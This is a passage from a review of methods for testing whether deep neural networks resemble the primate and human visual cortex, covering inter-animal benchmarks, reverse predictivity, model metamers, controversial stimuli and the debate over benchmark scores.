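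Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turn this informal idea into theorems. One applies to two networks whose activity agrees up to a linear map both before and after a nonlinear step. The response of a unit that computes $\max(0, z)$ bends at $z = 0$. A linear map that preserves all the information can stretch or rotate the activity, but it can't remove the bend. The bends in the two networks must therefore fall in the same places, so individual units must match apart from their scale. If a layer has $d$ units and the task requires at least $m$ of them to be nonlinear, at least $m/d$ of the units must have a match. For example, if the task requires 80 units in a layer of 100, at least 80% must match.

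Another theorem extends this result to earlier layers. If two networks agree up to a linear map at their final layer, and neither has redundant units, their earlier layers must also match, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that similarity between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard tasks. They leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether learning tends to avoid the exceptional weights.

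On this view, ties between good networks are a success because they show that different designs arrive at the same solution. The shared directions that Chen and Bonner found fit this view well. But if all good networks converge, a tie supports the claim that the task favours certain features, and gives no reason to think that the highest-scoring network has the best mechanism. Zipser and Andersen's model of the parietal cortex led to much the same conclusion.

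Huang and colleagues' results support the principle, but not in its strongest form. They trained small convolutional networks to sort images into 7 to 100 classes and estimated the fraction of weight directions that barely affected the outputs. This fraction fell as the number of classes rose, as the principle predicts, and grew as the networks became wider. On harder tasks, the outputs also became more sensitive to changes along the directions that the method followed. Yet even in the smallest network on the hardest task, a large fraction of directions barely affected the outputs. The vision transformer's representations could also still change a great deal, even though it had learned all of ImageNet, a much harder task.

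Yamins and Nayebi could answer that these networks are far from minimal. A transformer with 22 million parameters has plenty of spare capacity, and the theorems imply little about a network with many redundant units. But this answer also weakens the argument for the visual cortex, because most networks that predict IT well are large, and the cortex itself probably has many neurons with similar tuning. If neither the networks nor the cortex is minimal, the theorems don't guarantee that they match.

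Huang and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks may resemble each other because training finds only a narrow subset of the available solutions. They steered the smaller transformer towards a larger one and raised the average CKA between them from 0.78 to 0.96, while the smaller network kept 96% of its predictions on the images used to hold its function fixed. The task therefore had not determined how similar the two networks would be. If gradient descent causes much of the similarity between networks, a brain that learns by other rules might reach a different solution to the same task.

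The brain also has to meet demands that a classification benchmark leaves out. For example, its neurons are noisy, so a memory that a small disturbance can erase would be of little use to an animal. One of Huang and colleagues' altered memory networks was less robust to such disturbances than the original. Requiring networks to withstand them would make the task harder and rule out some of the alternatives, as Cao and Yamins would expect.

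## Stricter tests of whether a network resembles a brain

The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model would get, but even another monkey's IT would fall short of it. Brains differ in tuning and size, so one animal's neurons can't predict another's perfectly, even without noise. Thobani and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of neurons in the human neocortex varies up to twofold between people. Several groups now instead consider a network a good model of a brain area if it resembles that area in one animal as closely as the same area in another animal does. This standard is lower than the noise ceiling on any single score, but researchers can make it stricter by requiring the network to match a brain in all the ways that two brains match each other.

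### The NeuroAI Turing Test

In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, extend this idea to internal activity. A model of a whole animal has to match both its behaviour and its neural responses, while researchers can test a model of one brain area on the responses alone:

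1. Choose a measure of similarity, such as RSA or linear regression.
2. Compute it between every pair of animals.
3. Compute it between the network and each animal.
4. Compare the two sets of scores. The network passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference and the network's scores aren't systematically worse.

With few animals, the statistical test has almost no power. Two macaques give two scores between animals (one in each direction) and two between the network and an animal. Even the worst result for the network, having the two lowest scores, would occur by chance one time in six, so no network can fail the test at the usual 5% level. The verdict then depends entirely on the average scores.

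Both sets of scores need a correction for noise, and the usual one is not enough when the predictor is another animal, because its neurons are noisy too. Feather and colleagues use

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{raw}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{target}}\; r_{\text{map}}}}$$

where $r_{\text{target}}$ is the reliability of the neuron being predicted and $r_{\text{map}}$ is the agreement between predictions fitted to two separate halves of the trials. With a raw correlation of 0.45, a target reliability of 0.75 and a mapping reliability of 0.80, the corrected value is 0.58. Correcting only for the target would give 0.52 and make the two animals look less alike than they are.

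Feather and colleagues report that networks reach about 90% of the agreement between monkeys on the IT recordings used in Brain-Score's benchmark. Much of the remaining distance to the noise ceiling may therefore reflect differences between individual monkeys, not features that the networks lack. But Qian and colleagues used the same experiment to compare decisions and found that monkeys agreed with each other about twice as well as networks agreed with them. A network can pass the test with one measure and fail it with another, and the test doesn't specify which to use. Networks also remain well below the agreement between animals in some other brain areas, such as monkeys' dorsomedial frontal cortex.

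Researchers must also decide how to estimate the agreement between subjects. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compute a lower estimate by predicting one person's data from one other person's, and an upper estimate by predicting it from the average of all the others. Averaging reduces noise and individual differences. If the lower estimate were 0.40 and the upper one 0.55, a network scoring 0.48 would pass only by the lower standard.

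Neither estimate is clearly right, so it seems best to report both. The lower one can be too lenient because it compares the network with a poorly measured brain. A hundred recorded neurons are a small sample of an animal's IT, whereas a network can contribute every unit in a layer. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking whether the agreement keeps rising as researchers add neurons, images or repetitions. They also allow researchers to combine the neurons of all the other animals into one source. The upper estimate can be too demanding because no individual brain has to predict another as well as an average does.

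### Which mapping do two brains need?

Linear regression can combine a network's features in almost any proportions. If a more restricted mapping is enough to match one animal's brain to another's, linear regression is too lenient a test of the network. Thobani and colleagues therefore propose choosing the allowed mappings by comparing animals with each other. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that still maps responses from one animal to another as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it. For example, one-to-one pairings of neurons are a stricter set than linear mappings because they are only a few of the possible linear mappings.

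Nobody can search all possible sets of functions, so Thobani and colleagues compared a few candidates. They began with simulated animals, which were copies of an AlexNet trained without labels, each with different starting weights and a different order of training images. Each unit applied the softplus function, $f(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output then received noise resembling that of spiking neurons.

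In the middle layers, linear regression predicted one copy's activations from another's only moderately well after softplus, but the relationship was close to linear before softplus. The copies became less similar at each nonlinearity and more similar again at the next layer's weighted sums, which Thobani and colleagues call the zippering effect.

A case with one unit in each network shows how this can happen. Suppose that the weighted sum in network B is always the negative of the one in network A:

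| Image | A before softplus | B before softplus | A after softplus | B after softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Before softplus, a straight line relates the two units perfectly. Afterwards, the three points lie on a curve, so no linear regression can fit them exactly. The zippering transform solves this by undoing the nonlinearity, applying a linear map $W$ and then restoring the nonlinearity:

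$$\hat a_B = f\big(W f^{-1}(a_A)\big)$$

For the first image, it turns 2.13 back into 2, changes the sign, and applies softplus to get 0.13.

This effect also limits Yamins and Nayebi's theorem about matching units, which requires two networks to agree up to a linear map both before and after a nonlinear step. Although the simulated networks share a design and a task, they largely agree in this way before the step but not after it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their units match.

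#### Accuracy and specificity

The zippering transform predicted one simulated network's responses from another's much more accurately than linear regression did. A flexible seven-layer network trained on responses to a million images did not do substantially better, which suggests that the transform's accuracy was close to the best possible.

Soft matching did worst. This method pairs single units, but splits the pairings when one population is larger. If there are two units on one side and three on the other, each of the two has a total weight of 1/2 to distribute and each of the three receives 1/3. The method chooses the weights $T_{ij}$ that maximise

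$$\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,C_{ij}$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ in one population and unit $j$ in the other. It is sensitive to the tuning of individual units, so many researchers expected it to be better than regression at telling different mechanisms apart, even if it predicted less accurately.

To test this, Thobani and colleagues measured specificity, meaning how well a mapping aligns the same layer in different networks while keeping different layers apart:

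$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Here $a$ is the average dissimilarity to the same layer in other networks and $b$ is the average dissimilarity to other layers. Soft matching had lower specificity than linear regression, and the zippering transform had the highest. The seven-layer network was less specific than the zippering transform because it also predicted responses between different layers too well.

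Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no real conflict between accuracy and specificity, but this result comes partly from their formula. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, $s$ is 0.67. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$, the difference $b - a$ is still 0.4, but $s$ falls to 0.44 because corresponding layers match less well. A researcher who cares only about the difference could rank the methods differently.

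#### Mice and people

The researchers didn't know the activation function of the neurons recorded in 31 mice, so they approximated it. The approximate zippering transform still predicted one mouse's responses from the others' more accurately than linear regression, and soft matching again did worst. This suggests that the responses of real animals also differ by a nonlinearity, but the evidence is indirect because the recordings contain firing rates, not the summed inputs to each neuron.

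In human fMRI, ridge regression was the most accurate and specific method, and zippering gave no clear advantage. A voxel pools so many neurons that the effect of each neuron's nonlinearity may disappear. The strictest adequate mapping therefore depends on the recording method as well as the brain.

The fMRI results also conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who found that soft matching recovered the order of brain regions better than looser mappings did. Thobani and colleagues found that ridge regression tracked the visual hierarchy better than soft matching. The two groups used different regions and scoring methods, so ruling out soft matching would be premature.

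The method has so far identified the best of a handful of candidates but has not found the class its definition describes. Some brain areas may need a mapping that is stricter than zippering but looser than soft matching. Thobani and colleagues suggest one that would restrict the linear step to small groups of neurons.

### Predicting the network from the brain

If a network and a brain are alike, each should predict the other. Standard benchmarks only use the network to predict neurons, which can hide a large mismatch. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, and 100 of them together capture everything that IT neurons respond to, while the other 900 respond to things that IT ignores. A regression can give those 900 units weights of zero and predict every neuron perfectly. Predicting the units from the neurons would fail for 90% of the units.

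Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, measured how well neurons in macaque IT predict network units. According to Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), they recorded from 288 sites in two monkeys and used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object. Networks that explained about half of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained many units that the neurons could not predict. Each monkey's neurons predicted the other's about equally well. Exame also reports that increasing a network's capacity tended to improve its predictions of neurons and make its own units harder to predict.

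The comparison between monkeys is an important control, but it leaves some doubt about sampling. The samples from both monkeys were small and came from the same area, so we would expect symmetry between them. An unpredictable unit might still match IT neurons that the electrodes missed, or neurons in another area.

Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and the ones it predicts poorly "unique". In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), they report that the common units were better at predicting how well people and monkeys told objects apart. This suggests that the common units are the more useful part of the model. However, IT neurons that another monkey's IT predicted well were also better at predicting human behaviour. The poorly predicted neurons are still part of a brain, so poor predictability alone doesn't show that a feature is not brain-like.

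#### Topographic networks

Neurons with similar tuning tend to lie close together in the visual cortex. Topographic networks imitate this by giving each unit a position on a simulated sheet and adding a spatial penalty to the training objective that encourages neighbouring units to respond alike. In earlier work, these networks predicted brain responses no better than ordinary networks when the two were compared using linear regression. They did better when units were paired one-to-one with the brain, but this pairing gave poor predictions for every network, so the result was weak evidence in their favour.

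Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison with human fMRI, using ridge regression in both directions. The networks again predicted brain responses almost equally well, but they differed strongly in how well brain responses predicted them. Topographic networks with a moderate spatial penalty scored best in this second direction, and earlier work had also found that they best reproduced the layout of the visual cortex. A two-way test can therefore detect a difference that the usual score doesn't show, without using a mapping that predicts badly.

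It's less clear how the topographic networks differ from those trained without a spatial penalty. They may contain fewer features that the brain lacks, or they may simply be less complex. A spatial penalty makes neighbouring units more alike, which could reduce the number of dimensions in a layer and make its units easier to predict from any limited set of recordings.

#### Changing the score through the spectrum

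Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that dimensionality can matter a great deal. They trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR and added a penalty that controlled how the variance in one late layer was spread over its directions. They assumed that the variance of the $i$-th strongest direction follows

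$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the tenth direction has about 32% of the variance of the first. With $\alpha = 1.4$, it has about 4%, so the layer has fewer effective dimensions.

The researchers tested the networks on the IT recordings behind Brain-Score's benchmark, without using any neural data in training. In the networks with the steepest spectra, the share of variance in the units that IT could explain rose from 12% to 29%. To combine the two directions, Kostousov and colleagues used

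$$B = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

where $F$ is the variance that the network explains in the neurons and $R$ is the variance that the neurons explain in the network. This score is high only if both are high. It rose from about 20% to 31%.

Their own figures suggest that the loss in forward prediction was larger than the modest one they describe. If $B = 31$ and $R = 29$ come from the same networks, $F$ must be about 33%. The starting values of 20 and 12 imply that $F$ was originally at least 45%. The networks became more symmetrical partly because they got worse at predicting neurons.

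A steeper spectrum probably makes units easier to predict because they share more of their variance. If every unit represented the same single feature, and IT represented that feature well, IT could predict the whole layer, but the layer would be a very poor model of IT. Reverse prediction is therefore only useful together with forward prediction. Even a better combined score doesn't show that a network has learned more of what IT does.

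Task demands may also raise or lower the measured match. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compares 38 networks with IT recordings made while monkeys either viewed images passively or had to discriminate objects in the same images. The networks matched the recordings less well when the monkeys were doing the task. Most benchmarks use recordings from passive viewing, so they may miss this mismatch.

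### How each area relates to the others

A network layer can predict V1 as well as another person's V1 does, yet relate quite differently to the rest of the visual cortex. Höfling and colleagues test for this with alignment patterns. They compare one person's V1 with every visual area in another person and list the scores. They then make the same kind of list for a network layer and correlate the two lists. With invented scores for three areas, where MT is an area that responds to motion, the lists might be:

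| Compared with a second person's | V1 | V4 | MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's V1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Network layer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The layer matches V1 as well as the first person's V1 does, but it resembles MT too much. The correlation between the lists is only 0.5.

The researchers applied this to fMRI from ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. They tested 47 networks, including image and video models trained with and without labels. V-JEPA 2 had the highest overall scores, but very different networks, including CLIP, did about as well in most brain areas. The results again depended on the measure. With linear prediction, the best networks reached or exceeded the agreement between people in almost every area, but with RSA they did not.

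The alignment patterns were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks with nearly the same score for an area could have quite different patterns. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a high prediction score may be enough for a network used as a tool, for instance to predict responses to new images, but that a claim about shared computation needs stronger evidence.

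A good pattern is not enough either. Correlation ignores the overall level, so a layer with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the example would get a perfect pattern score despite matching every area half as well as the first person's V1 does. Some of the pattern could also come from the scanner, because fMRI blurs together signals from neighbouring areas. This could make those areas look alike in everyone, and a network has no such blurring. Recordings from single neurons in several areas would help to rule this out.

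### Which dimensions a prediction recovers

A prediction score is an average, so it doesn't show which parts of a response a network gets right. Suppose a brain area's responses vary equally along two directions. A network that predicts all the variance along one direction and none along the other explains 50% of the total, the same as a network that predicts half the variance along each.

Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a method that can separate such cases:

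1. Split the repeated scans of one person into two halves and predict each half from the other. The directions in voxel space that reliably appear in the predictions form the reference, and more reliable directions get more weight.
2. Predict the same person's responses from another person or from a network, and find the directions that these predictions span.
3. For each reference direction $u_j$, compute the overlap

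$$c_j = \|Q^\top u_j\|^2$$

where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the predictions. The overlap is 1 if the predictions fully include the direction and 0 if they are perpendicular to it. If the predictions span a single direction 30 degrees away from $u_j$, the overlap is $\cos^2 30° = 0.75$.

They applied the method to fMRI from eight people who repeatedly viewed the same 515 images. In areas V1 to V4, three directions accounted for 88.6% of the reference weight on average. Predictions from another person's brain overlapped with the leading direction by 0.96 on average, and with the first ten by a weighted average of 0.87. People therefore share the most reliable dimensions almost completely and the weaker ones somewhat less. This gives researchers a standard for each dimension instead of one overall number.

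In some cases, a trained network and an untrained copy with random weights predicted brain responses about equally well but recovered different dimensions. Comparing these dimensions is useful because the usual score can't show whether trained and untrained networks succeed in the same way. Konkle and Alvarez found that untrained networks often do surprisingly well in early visual areas after fitting.

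The overlap shows whether the predicted patterns vary along a dimension, but the predictions along that dimension could still be wrong for most images. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use the overlap alongside prediction accuracy. The reference omits any dimension that the scanner can't measure reliably, and the study didn't include the higher areas that are most important for object recognition.

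## Tests with images made to expose differences

Most of the experiments described so far used photographs, or computer-generated objects on natural backgrounds. Many features vary together in such images. Faces, for example, share colours and textures as well as a shape, so a model that responds only to skin texture can predict the activity of a neuron that responds only to the shape of a face.

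Several groups have chosen or built images on which a model is likely to fail, or on which two models make different predictions. Ordinary photographs can hide the differences between models because their visual features are often correlated. Suppose a noiseless neuron responds to shape, as does model A, while model B responds to texture. If shape and texture correlate at 0.9 across a set of photographs, A's predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at 1 and B's at 0.9. Noise in real recordings could easily hide that difference. If the researcher pairs shapes with textures at random, B's correlation drops to about zero while A's stays at 1.

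### Controlling neurons with synthetic images

An encoding model predicts a neuron's response to any image, including a newly generated one. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a network as an encoding model to design images for sites in macaque V4. Their method works like feature visualisation, except that it raises the predicted response of a recorded site instead of the activation of a network unit. The researchers then showed the finished image to the monkey and checked whether the site responded as intended.

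The synthetic images pushed the targeted sites beyond their natural levels of activity. Bashivan and colleagues could also control several sites independently, even when their receptive fields overlapped. Overlap makes this much harder, because the program can't leave one site's part of the image blank, and the model has to capture how the sites' preferences differ. Bashivan and colleagues describe the control as unprecedented but not yet perfect, and expect more accurate networks to improve it.

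This is a demanding test, because the model has to be right about images and firing rates outside the range used to fit it, but passing it doesn't show that the network works like V4. For a small image change of a given size, the increase in a neuron's firing is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the model's direction and the direction that would raise firing fastest. A model whose direction is off by 60 degrees therefore still achieves half of the largest possible increase. The method also tests only images that the model predicts will work, so it will probably miss a neuron's strong response to something the model doesn't represent.

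### Predictions for unfamiliar images

Finding images that strongly activate a neuron is easier than predicting its response to every image. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) examined V4 recordings from three macaques that had seen natural and synthetic images. The natural images showed rendered objects on photographic backgrounds, and the synthetic ones were optimised patterns with no nameable object. For each of 38 networks, the researchers fitted encoding models to half of the natural images, then tested them on the other half and on the synthetic images. Scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on natural images, but only from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones.

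The drop in prediction accuracy from natural to synthetic images varied greatly between neurons. With a ResNet-50, the correlation between predicted and measured responses to natural images exceeded 0.6 at 85% of sites and was never below 0.4. For synthetic images, it exceeded 0.6 at only 38% of sites and was below 0.4 at 40%.

One possible explanation is that the network lacks the features these neurons respond to. To test this, Ren and Bashivan fitted the regression to responses to synthetic images. It then predicted responses to other synthetic images better, but hardly predicted responses to natural ones at all. So the network's activity can predict the neurons' responses fairly well within either set, but with different regression weights for each. This could happen if some features vary little in the images used for fitting.

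The results also bear on Zhuang and colleagues' finding that supervised and unsupervised networks tied. Ren and Bashivan compared a supervised network with four unsupervised ones of the same design, trained with SimCLR, instance recognition, local aggregation and Momentum Contrast (MoCo), another contrastive method. None of the four was significantly better than the supervised network on natural images. On synthetic images, however, MoCo was substantially better, and this also held for a shallower and a deeper network. This difference between training methods did not show up in the usual test with natural images. Since only one of the four unsupervised methods had this advantage, the absence of labels alone can't explain it.

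Ren and Bashivan tested 33 of the networks on ImageNet photographs and on four harder collections, which included sketches, paintings and corrupted photographs. They found no significant relation between a network's recognition accuracy on any of these sets and how well it predicted V4 responses to either natural or synthetic images.

In adversarial training, a network learns to correctly classify adversarial examples. These are images with a tiny change that people barely notice, computed to make a network misclassify them. Most networks trained this way predicted responses to synthetic images better than a standard ResNet-50 did. The benefit was largest when the changes used in training were of intermediate size, and the networks most resistant to adversarial examples were not the best predictors.

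Models with nearly equal scores can also disagree about individual images. For each neuron, Ren and Bashivan picked five encoding models whose scores differed by no more than 2%. The correlations between these models' predictions varied widely, so some pairs made quite different predictions for the same images. Ren and Bashivan report that combining the predictions of several models gave better results than single models, as we would expect if the models make partly different mistakes.

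Predictions can fail on ordinary photographs too. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and Cao (2024) recorded from IT in seven monkeys over 109 sessions, using 8,233 natural images. They divided the images so that the test set differed systematically from the training set. In the worst case, the encoding models performed only 20% as well as they did on test images similar to the training images.

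The distance between the test and training images largely predicted the size of the drop. Madan and colleagues measured it as the cosine distance between the images' representations in a network trained to recognise objects. Cosine distance is 0 if two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. A score from a random split of one image set therefore mostly measures how well a model predicts responses to more images of the same kind.

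### Model metamers

Researchers can study what a network ignores rather than what it responds to. Two stimuli are metamers if they differ physically but produce the same response in a system. For example, two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour. If a layer stored only the sum of two pixels' brightnesses, an image with values of 0.2 and 0.8 would be a metamer of one with 0.5 and 0.5.

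Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for real networks and asked people what they saw:

1. Record the activity $a(x_0)$ that a natural image $x_0$ produces in one layer.
2. Start from random noise $x$ and adjust its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{\|a(x)-a(x_0)\|}{\|a(x_0)\|}$$

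3. Check that the match is far closer than for random pairs of natural images, and that the network puts both images in the same category.
4. Ask people to choose which of 16 categories the new image belongs to.

In a feedforward network, two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer. The network therefore classifies the metamer of a dog as a dog, whatever it looks like. If the human visual system discards everything that the network discards, people should also see a dog.

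Feather and colleagues tested ten networks trained in standard ways, five on ImageNet and five on larger datasets. People recognised metamers from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition declined with depth and was close to chance (about 6%) at the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. The ImageNet networks included the two with the highest scores on Brain-Score's neural benchmark at the time of the experiment.

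| Training or design | Recognition of metamers from late layers |
|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet or larger datasets | Near chance |
| No labels (four networks) | Near chance, though some networks did better in middle layers |
| Labels, with altered textures | No better than standard training |
| Adversarial training | Clearly better, but worse than for natural images |
| Less aliasing | Little improvement, but a large one in middle layers |

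The networks trained without labels used SimCLR, MoCo, a related method called BYOL, and the instance-prototype method of Konkle and Alvarez. They failed even though these objectives explicitly train a network to ignore what people consider irrelevant, such as how a photograph is cropped. A network can also discard information that people depend on, and its loss won't increase as long as the training images stay distinct from one another. Labels are therefore not the source of the problem.

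Standard networks tend to classify photographs by texture more than people do. Training on images with altered textures reduces this tendency but didn't make the metamers any easier to recognise, so texture bias isn't the main cause either. Reducing aliasing, the false patterns that arise when a network samples its activity too coarsely, helped people recognise metamers from the middle layers of an AlexNet.

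#### What the metamer test measures

Metamers from a standard network were usually unrecognisable to other networks as well. Across 219 layers, metamers that other networks recognised tended to be the ones people recognised. Each network seems to be insensitive to some image differences that affect both people and other networks, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities.

Individual people might have such peculiarities too, which is hard to rule out because nobody can compute metamers for a human brain. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design reduced the models' peculiarities considerably, so a system can recognise objects without having them to the same degree.

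The test also measures something that neural predictivity mostly does not measure. Across 26 networks, Brain-Score results for V1, V2, V4 and IT were not significantly related to how well people recognised metamers from the best-matching layer. The IT measurements were reliable enough that they could have shown a correlation of up to 0.92. Brain-Score results were also fairly similar across networks, even though recognition differed greatly.

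Passing the test is weak evidence for a network. A system that simply copied its input would pass perfectly, since its only metamer for an image would be the image itself. The features of a network that fails may still exist in the brain. Feather and colleagues conclude only that those features are not enough to explain how people recognise objects.

### Controversial stimuli

A metamer tests one network at a time. To compare two, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, synthesised images on which the networks disagree. An image is controversial if one network confidently assigns it to one category and the other network confidently assigns it to another. A simple measure of this is

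$$c(x) = \min\big[P_A(y_1 \mid x),\; P_B(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

where $P_A(y_1 \mid x)$ is the probability that network A gives to category $y_1$ for image $x$, and $P_B(y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that network B gives to a different category $y_2$. If A is 90% sure that an image shows a 3 and B is 80% sure that it shows a 7, then $c$ is 0.8. If B gives the 7 only 10%, $c$ is 0.1. Starting from noise, a program can change the pixels step by step to raise $c$.

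People then classify the images. No answer can agree with both networks, so every clear answer is evidence against at least one. Ordinary photographs don't guarantee this, because two good networks will classify most of them correctly.

*Controversial stimuli* (2019), an earlier version of the work, explains the advantage of controversial images over adversarial examples. To count a model's response to an adversarial example as a mistake, researchers have to assume that the image's original label is still correct. Controversial images need no correct label while the program is making them, because people supply the answer afterwards. The program can therefore change an image by any amount.

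Golan and colleagues compared a wide range of networks, including recurrent and adversarially trained ones. On handwritten digits, the models that best matched people had a generative component: they learned what images of each digit look like, not only how to tell the digits apart. A network can match people better than another does and still be a poor model, since people may reject both networks' answers.

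#### From decisions to brain responses

Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to representations in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*. They synthesised sets of faces for which different networks predict different distances between the faces, and compared these predictions with people's judgments of how different the faces looked.

A brain recording experiment may cover thousands of neurons or voxels, too many to design a separate stimulus for each. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, solved this problem for human hearing by making one set of sounds that is controversial across the whole auditory cortex.

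They compared a standard speech-recognition network with an adversarially trained version. On natural sounds, the two predicted fMRI responses about equally well. But their predictions were also almost as similar to each other as predictions from one network fitted to two different sets of sounds. The tie was therefore inevitable, whatever the brain was doing. To break it, Skrill and colleagues adjusted the sounds to minimise

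$$L = \sum_i \Big[\mathrm{cov}_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_m (\mathrm{var}_{m,i} - V_i)^2\Big]$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_i$ is the covariance between the two networks' predictions for voxel $i$, $\mathrm{var}_{m,i}$ is the variance of network $m$'s predictions, and $V_i$ is a target five times the variance for natural sounds. The first term makes the predictions unrelated. Without the second, the program could succeed by making sounds that all produce the same predicted response, which would be useless in a scanner.

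When six new people heard the sounds, the standard network's predictions were almost unrelated to the measured responses. The adversarially trained network predicted those responses slightly better than it predicted responses to natural sounds. The loss treated both networks alike, so the method didn't favour either. The study tested hearing rather than vision and compared only two networks, but it shows that networks that tie on natural stimuli can differ greatly in how well they predict responses to other stimuli.

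### Texture perception

A network may also match the ventral stream on objects without matching people on other things that the ventral stream does. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested this with 5,640 photographs of textures, which people had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped", "blotchy" and "scaly". They summarised each texture by its Gram matrix, which records how strongly every pair of channels is active at the same positions:

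$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

where $F_{im}$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $m$. The sum discards where things are in the image and keeps which features occur together. For example, a channel for vertical lines and a channel for red give a large entry if the lines are red, wherever they appear. Programs that generate artificial textures often use the same matrix.

The researchers used a clustering program to sort the matrices into 47 groups and measured how much information the groups gave about the human classes. Perfect agreement would give about 5.5 bits. The best layers of the 12 networks reached at most about 2.7 bits.

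Networks with higher Brain-Score results did no better. The correlation was −0.10 for the IT score, −0.26 for V2 and −0.13 for the overall average, and none was significant. With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. A network might also represent texture in a way that the Gram matrix doesn't capture. All 12 were convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's labels, and de Paolis and colleagues suggest trying networks trained without labels next.

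They also discuss networks' tendency to classify images by texture. Work they cite suggests that the layers contain information about both shape and texture, and that the preference for texture arises mainly in the final stage, which turns the representation into a decision. If so, a network can make a choice that a person would not, even though its earlier layers contain the information needed to choose as a person would.

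### Do benchmarks test hypotheses?

The broadest criticism of benchmark scores comes from psychology. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) distinguish controlled experiments from prediction-based ones. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one property of the images to test a hypothesis. For instance, comparing photographs with line drawings can show how much people rely on shape. In a prediction-based experiment, the images vary in many ways at once, and the model gets one score for all of them.

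Brain-Score's IT benchmark illustrates the complaint. The original experiment systematically varied the size, position and orientation of objects, but the benchmark averages over these changes, so its score doesn't show whether a network handles changes in size as IT does. Brain-Score also averages over the controlled comparisons in one of its behavioural datasets, including photographs against line drawings.

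Bowers and colleagues add that researchers usually compare networks that differ in several ways, so they can't attribute a better score to any one difference. This criticism applies less to Zhuang and colleagues, who controlled the design of their networks, though Bowers and colleagues quote them as an example of overconfident claims about networks. Zhuang and colleagues didn't control the images, however, so they couldn't tell which visual features produced the match.

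The article's strongest claim is that networks account for almost no findings from psychological research on vision. It also questions the assumption that evolution optimised human vision for classifying objects. Contrastive networks don't depend on that assumption, although people still test them on classification.

#### The replies

In a commentary published with the article, Schrimpf and his co-authors object that Bowers and colleagues reject networks as the leading models of vision without producing alternatives, and that they avoid the public platforms on which researchers could compare models. Bowers and colleagues point to psychological models that explain many of the key experiments, but concede that these models can't identify objects in photographs. Schrimpf and his co-authors therefore want a model that works on any image, while Bowers and colleagues want one that explains why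 people's performance changes when an experimenter changes the image. Networks could be the best available models by the first standard and still be bad by the second.

Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend neural networks as a general framework for psychology. In their view, the same network can help researchers study both the overall organisation of human cognition and individual psychological effects, which earlier models usually treated one at a time.

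Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, largely accept the criticism. They report that the mismatch between network and human strategies grows as networks become larger and more accurate, but they expect better data and learning algorithms to fix it.

#### What later experiments settled

Bowers and colleagues were right that a good average score on natural images can hide a serious mismatch. The controversial sounds are the most direct evidence, because two networks that had tied on natural sounds scored very differently on them. The metamers show a similar mismatch in vision, in networks that ranked at the top of Brain-Score.

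The same experiments weaken the contrast between prediction and controlled experiments, because they combine the two. Skrill and colleagues manipulated their stimuli to test whether adversarial training makes a network more like the auditory cortex, and measured the result with an ordinary prediction score. The weakness of prediction-based comparisons lies more in the choice of stimuli than in the use of prediction.

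It is still unclear whether better training can close the gap, as Linsley and Serre expect. Adversarial training made metamers easier to recognise and improved predictions of V4 responses to synthetic images and of responses to controversial sounds, so at least some failures come from the networks' training and not their general design. But late-layer metamers remained harder to recognise than natural images in every network that Feather and colleagues studied. None of these experiments tested whether the improved networks reproduce the wider range of psychological findings that Bowers and colleagues want a model to explain.
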